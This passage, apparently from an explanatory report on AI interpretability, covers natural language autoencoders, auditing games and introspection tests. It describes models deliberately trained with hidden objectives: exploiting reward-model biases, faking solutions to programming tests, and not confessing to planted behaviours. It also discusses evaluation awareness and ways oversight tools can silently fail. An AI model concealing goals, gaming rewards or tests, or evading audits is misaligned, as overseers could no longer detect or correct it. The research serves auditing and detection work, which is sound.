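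Checking a description of what a model believes is harder, because nobody can look up the belief. To check descriptions of evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made tests more or less realistic, steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, and compared tests with real use. The descriptions mostly changed in the expected direction. For 10 of 16 evaluations, they mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The measure can also miss some of the awareness a model openly expresses, as it did on one test, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

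The main weakness is that many of the claims are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 that show 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% about names and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. They recommend relying on themes, especially those that recur over several tokens. But they could measure accuracy only for claims about the input text, and these rates may not apply to claims about the model's thoughts.

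A natural language autoencoder can reconstruct a model's internal activity well even when its description of that activity is false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two autoencoders for a small model with 7 billion weights, one trained normally and the other trained from deliberately false summaries. The second scored 0.68 for reconstruction, against 0.70 for the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

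### Does inside access help an investigator?

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in the reward model, the program that scores replies during training. The model had learned from fake research papers that reward models share odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. It then learned to write replies that fit those biases without revealing why.

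Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, and it failed. This suggests that greater access helps, but it doesn't show how much the activations contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the supposed preferences.

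Later work with AI investigators supports that doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an experiment by Bricken and colleagues in which the investigators succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on other text. The first autoencoder may have helped partly by letting the investigators search those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained a natural language autoencoder on general text only. Investigators who could use it and talk to the model sometimes found the objective without seeing any training data. The technology site Noqta gives their success rate as 12% to 15%, compared with less than 3% for other methods. This is better evidence that activations themselves can help, though most attempts still failed. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned reward models when they came from just before the middle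 of the network, but not when they came from two-thirds of the way through. When investigators could search only the pretraining documents, searching worked so well that the autoencoder added nothing.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison across 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and had been trained not to confess to it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always talk to the model and sometimes had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

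| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation and many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many prepared openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without using activations, but they require more control over the text than most commercial products give users. Steering the models towards honesty hindered the investigator, which wasted time on faults that the models often admitted to but didn't have.

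The effect of the five tools that used the model's internals depended on how the researchers had trained the target. In models that had learned their behaviour from descriptions of it and then received the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points.

The benefit could be large for particular behaviours. One model argued against AI regulation when specific laws came up. In one version of that model, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. But with two of the tools that don't use activations, it succeeded in 15.

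These results depend on one investigator's skill as well as on what the tools can reveal. In a model that faked solutions to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of such tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have followed up on this evidence. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues put each behaviour into its model by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer internal traces than a tendency that develops during ordinary training.

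### Knowledge behind a badly placed threshold

When a probe finds the right answer but the model gives the wrong one, researchers often say that the model knows more than it shows. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tests whether finding such knowledge requires access to the model's activations.

One study gave small models 1,200 logic questions, each asking whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions followed and half contained a deliberate error. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, answered "yes" every time and so got half right. But a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

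The model's output probabilities contained most of the same information. Before a model chooses a token, it gives each possible token a score, called a logit. Let the margin be

m = score for "yes" − score for "no"

so that the model answers "yes" whenever m is above zero. The margin was above zero for every question, but it was usually higher when the conclusion was valid. On average it was 4.6 standard deviations too high. Moving the threshold up from zero, with no other change, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose the new threshold on 29 kinds of logical argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each kind in turn.

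| Weights in the model | Accuracy when choosing "yes" or "no" | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8 billion | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

An evaluator with "grey-box" access to token probabilities could therefore have found most of what the probe found. One with ordinary access could also have done well. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy to 81.4%, mainly by bringing the margin back to around zero. Letting the model reason in writing raised accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%.

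The probe kept a small advantage. Of the 82 questions that the 4-billion-weight model got wrong, the probe got 63% right. But when the task was to track an ant over several moves on a grid, the smallest model could not work out the longer paths, and both the probe and the margin did little better than chance.

In a related test, the models wrote their own conclusions. Ten simple features of the visible answers, such as length and format, predicted which conclusions were correct at least as well as a probe did. The study covers artificial tasks and models with at most 8 billion weights, so larger models may have more knowledge that does not appear in their output. Even so, a claim of hidden knowledge should include a comparison with the model's output probabilities.

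### Asking a model what it notices

Asking the model would be simpler than reading its activations. The addition example shows that its answer can be wrong, but a model might still be able to report some of its internal states. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by putting a known concept into the activations and asking the model whether it detected the change.

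Lindsey recorded a model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Adding the result to the model's activations during a later conversation injects the concept of bread without mentioning it. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. A report counted only if the model said it noticed the injection before writing the injected word, so that it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

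With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain its reports. But when it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. In one failure, where the injected concept was the ocean, the model denied detecting anything and then wrote that the ocean remained calm.

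A positive report is therefore much more informative than a denial. There were no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true false-alarm rate is probably no higher than about 3%. If half of all trials have an injection, a report raises the probability of an injection from 50% to at least about 87%, while the lack of a correct report lowers it only to about 45%.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested the same idea with an open-weight model and a stricter design. They injected a concept only while the model was processing an earlier exchange, and stopped injecting it before asking about it. With no background information, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. After the model had read an explanation of how it could access its earlier states, these rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. In some of the later layers the probability of "yes"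 came close to 100%, but the last two or three layers reduced it sharply. A model can therefore answer "no" even when its internal activity contains a signal of the injection.

The effect varies a great deal. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the same explanation lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, worse than guessing. Injections hardly changed answers to plain factual questions, but they moved answers to questions about common misconceptions by up to 26 percentage points. Singh and colleagues, whose work Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss, found that models could not reliably tell an injection from a matching change to the input text. The models may detect something odd without identifying it as a change to their activations. None of these experiments tests whether a model can accurately report why it made a choice.

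### Choosing between internal explanations

Being able to record all of a system's activity does not guarantee understanding how it works. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s microprocessor while it ran three video games. They could record everything the chip did, and they already knew how it worked. When they removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time, some removals stopped only *Donkey Kong* from running. These transistors were not responsible for *Donkey Kong* itself, but performed basic operations that only that game happened to need. The other methods also found patterns in the data without revealing how the chip processed information.

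Removing part of a language model has the same weakness, and it can also wrongly suggest that a part doesn't matter. For example, a network might have two identical units that each detect whether two switches are in different positions, and light a lamp if either unit is active. A researcher who removes either unit alone sees no change and may conclude that it does nothing. But each unit can produce the network's behaviour by itself, and removing both breaks it.

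Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several explanations often fit the same network, even a tiny one. They trained networks on simple logical functions and searched exhaustively for explanations. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have many interpretations. Studying a model's internal activity, like studying its behaviour, may therefore not be enough to single out one explanation.

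Méloux and colleagues also asked whether an explanation needs to be unique. For many purposes, it may be enough that the explanation predicts what happens when someone changes the model. This standard is reasonable if researchers make a specific prediction beforehand. Few wrong theories of the Dallas example would have predicted "Sacramento", but many could have predicted that removing the Texas features would make the answer worse.

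When methods agree, they can rule out more explanations than one method alone. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph independently showed the same thing, as the model's earlier answer contributed more than the calculator's.

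A reading of a model's activations is most convincing when evidence from outside the activations agrees with it, because two tools that read the same activations may share a mistake. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, even before there was any plausible clue. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and later found such examples in the data.

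A well-tested tool can stop working after the model is trained further. A probe's weights define a direction in one checkpoint's activations. If later training rotates the relevant direction by 60 degrees, the old probe picks up only cos 60°, or half, of the signal. It still returns a probability, but that number doesn't show that the signal has weakened. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns more generally that future systems may not have internal representations that people can interpret, and that developers could lose some oversight without noticing because they don't routinely track such properties.

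Developers can retest a probe on labelled examples whenever they update a model, and retrain the probe if its accuracy has fallen. This is easy for a probe that identifies the language of a text, because anyone who knows the language can supply the labels. But researchers have reliable labels for a model's aims only in special cases, such as models they trained for auditing games.
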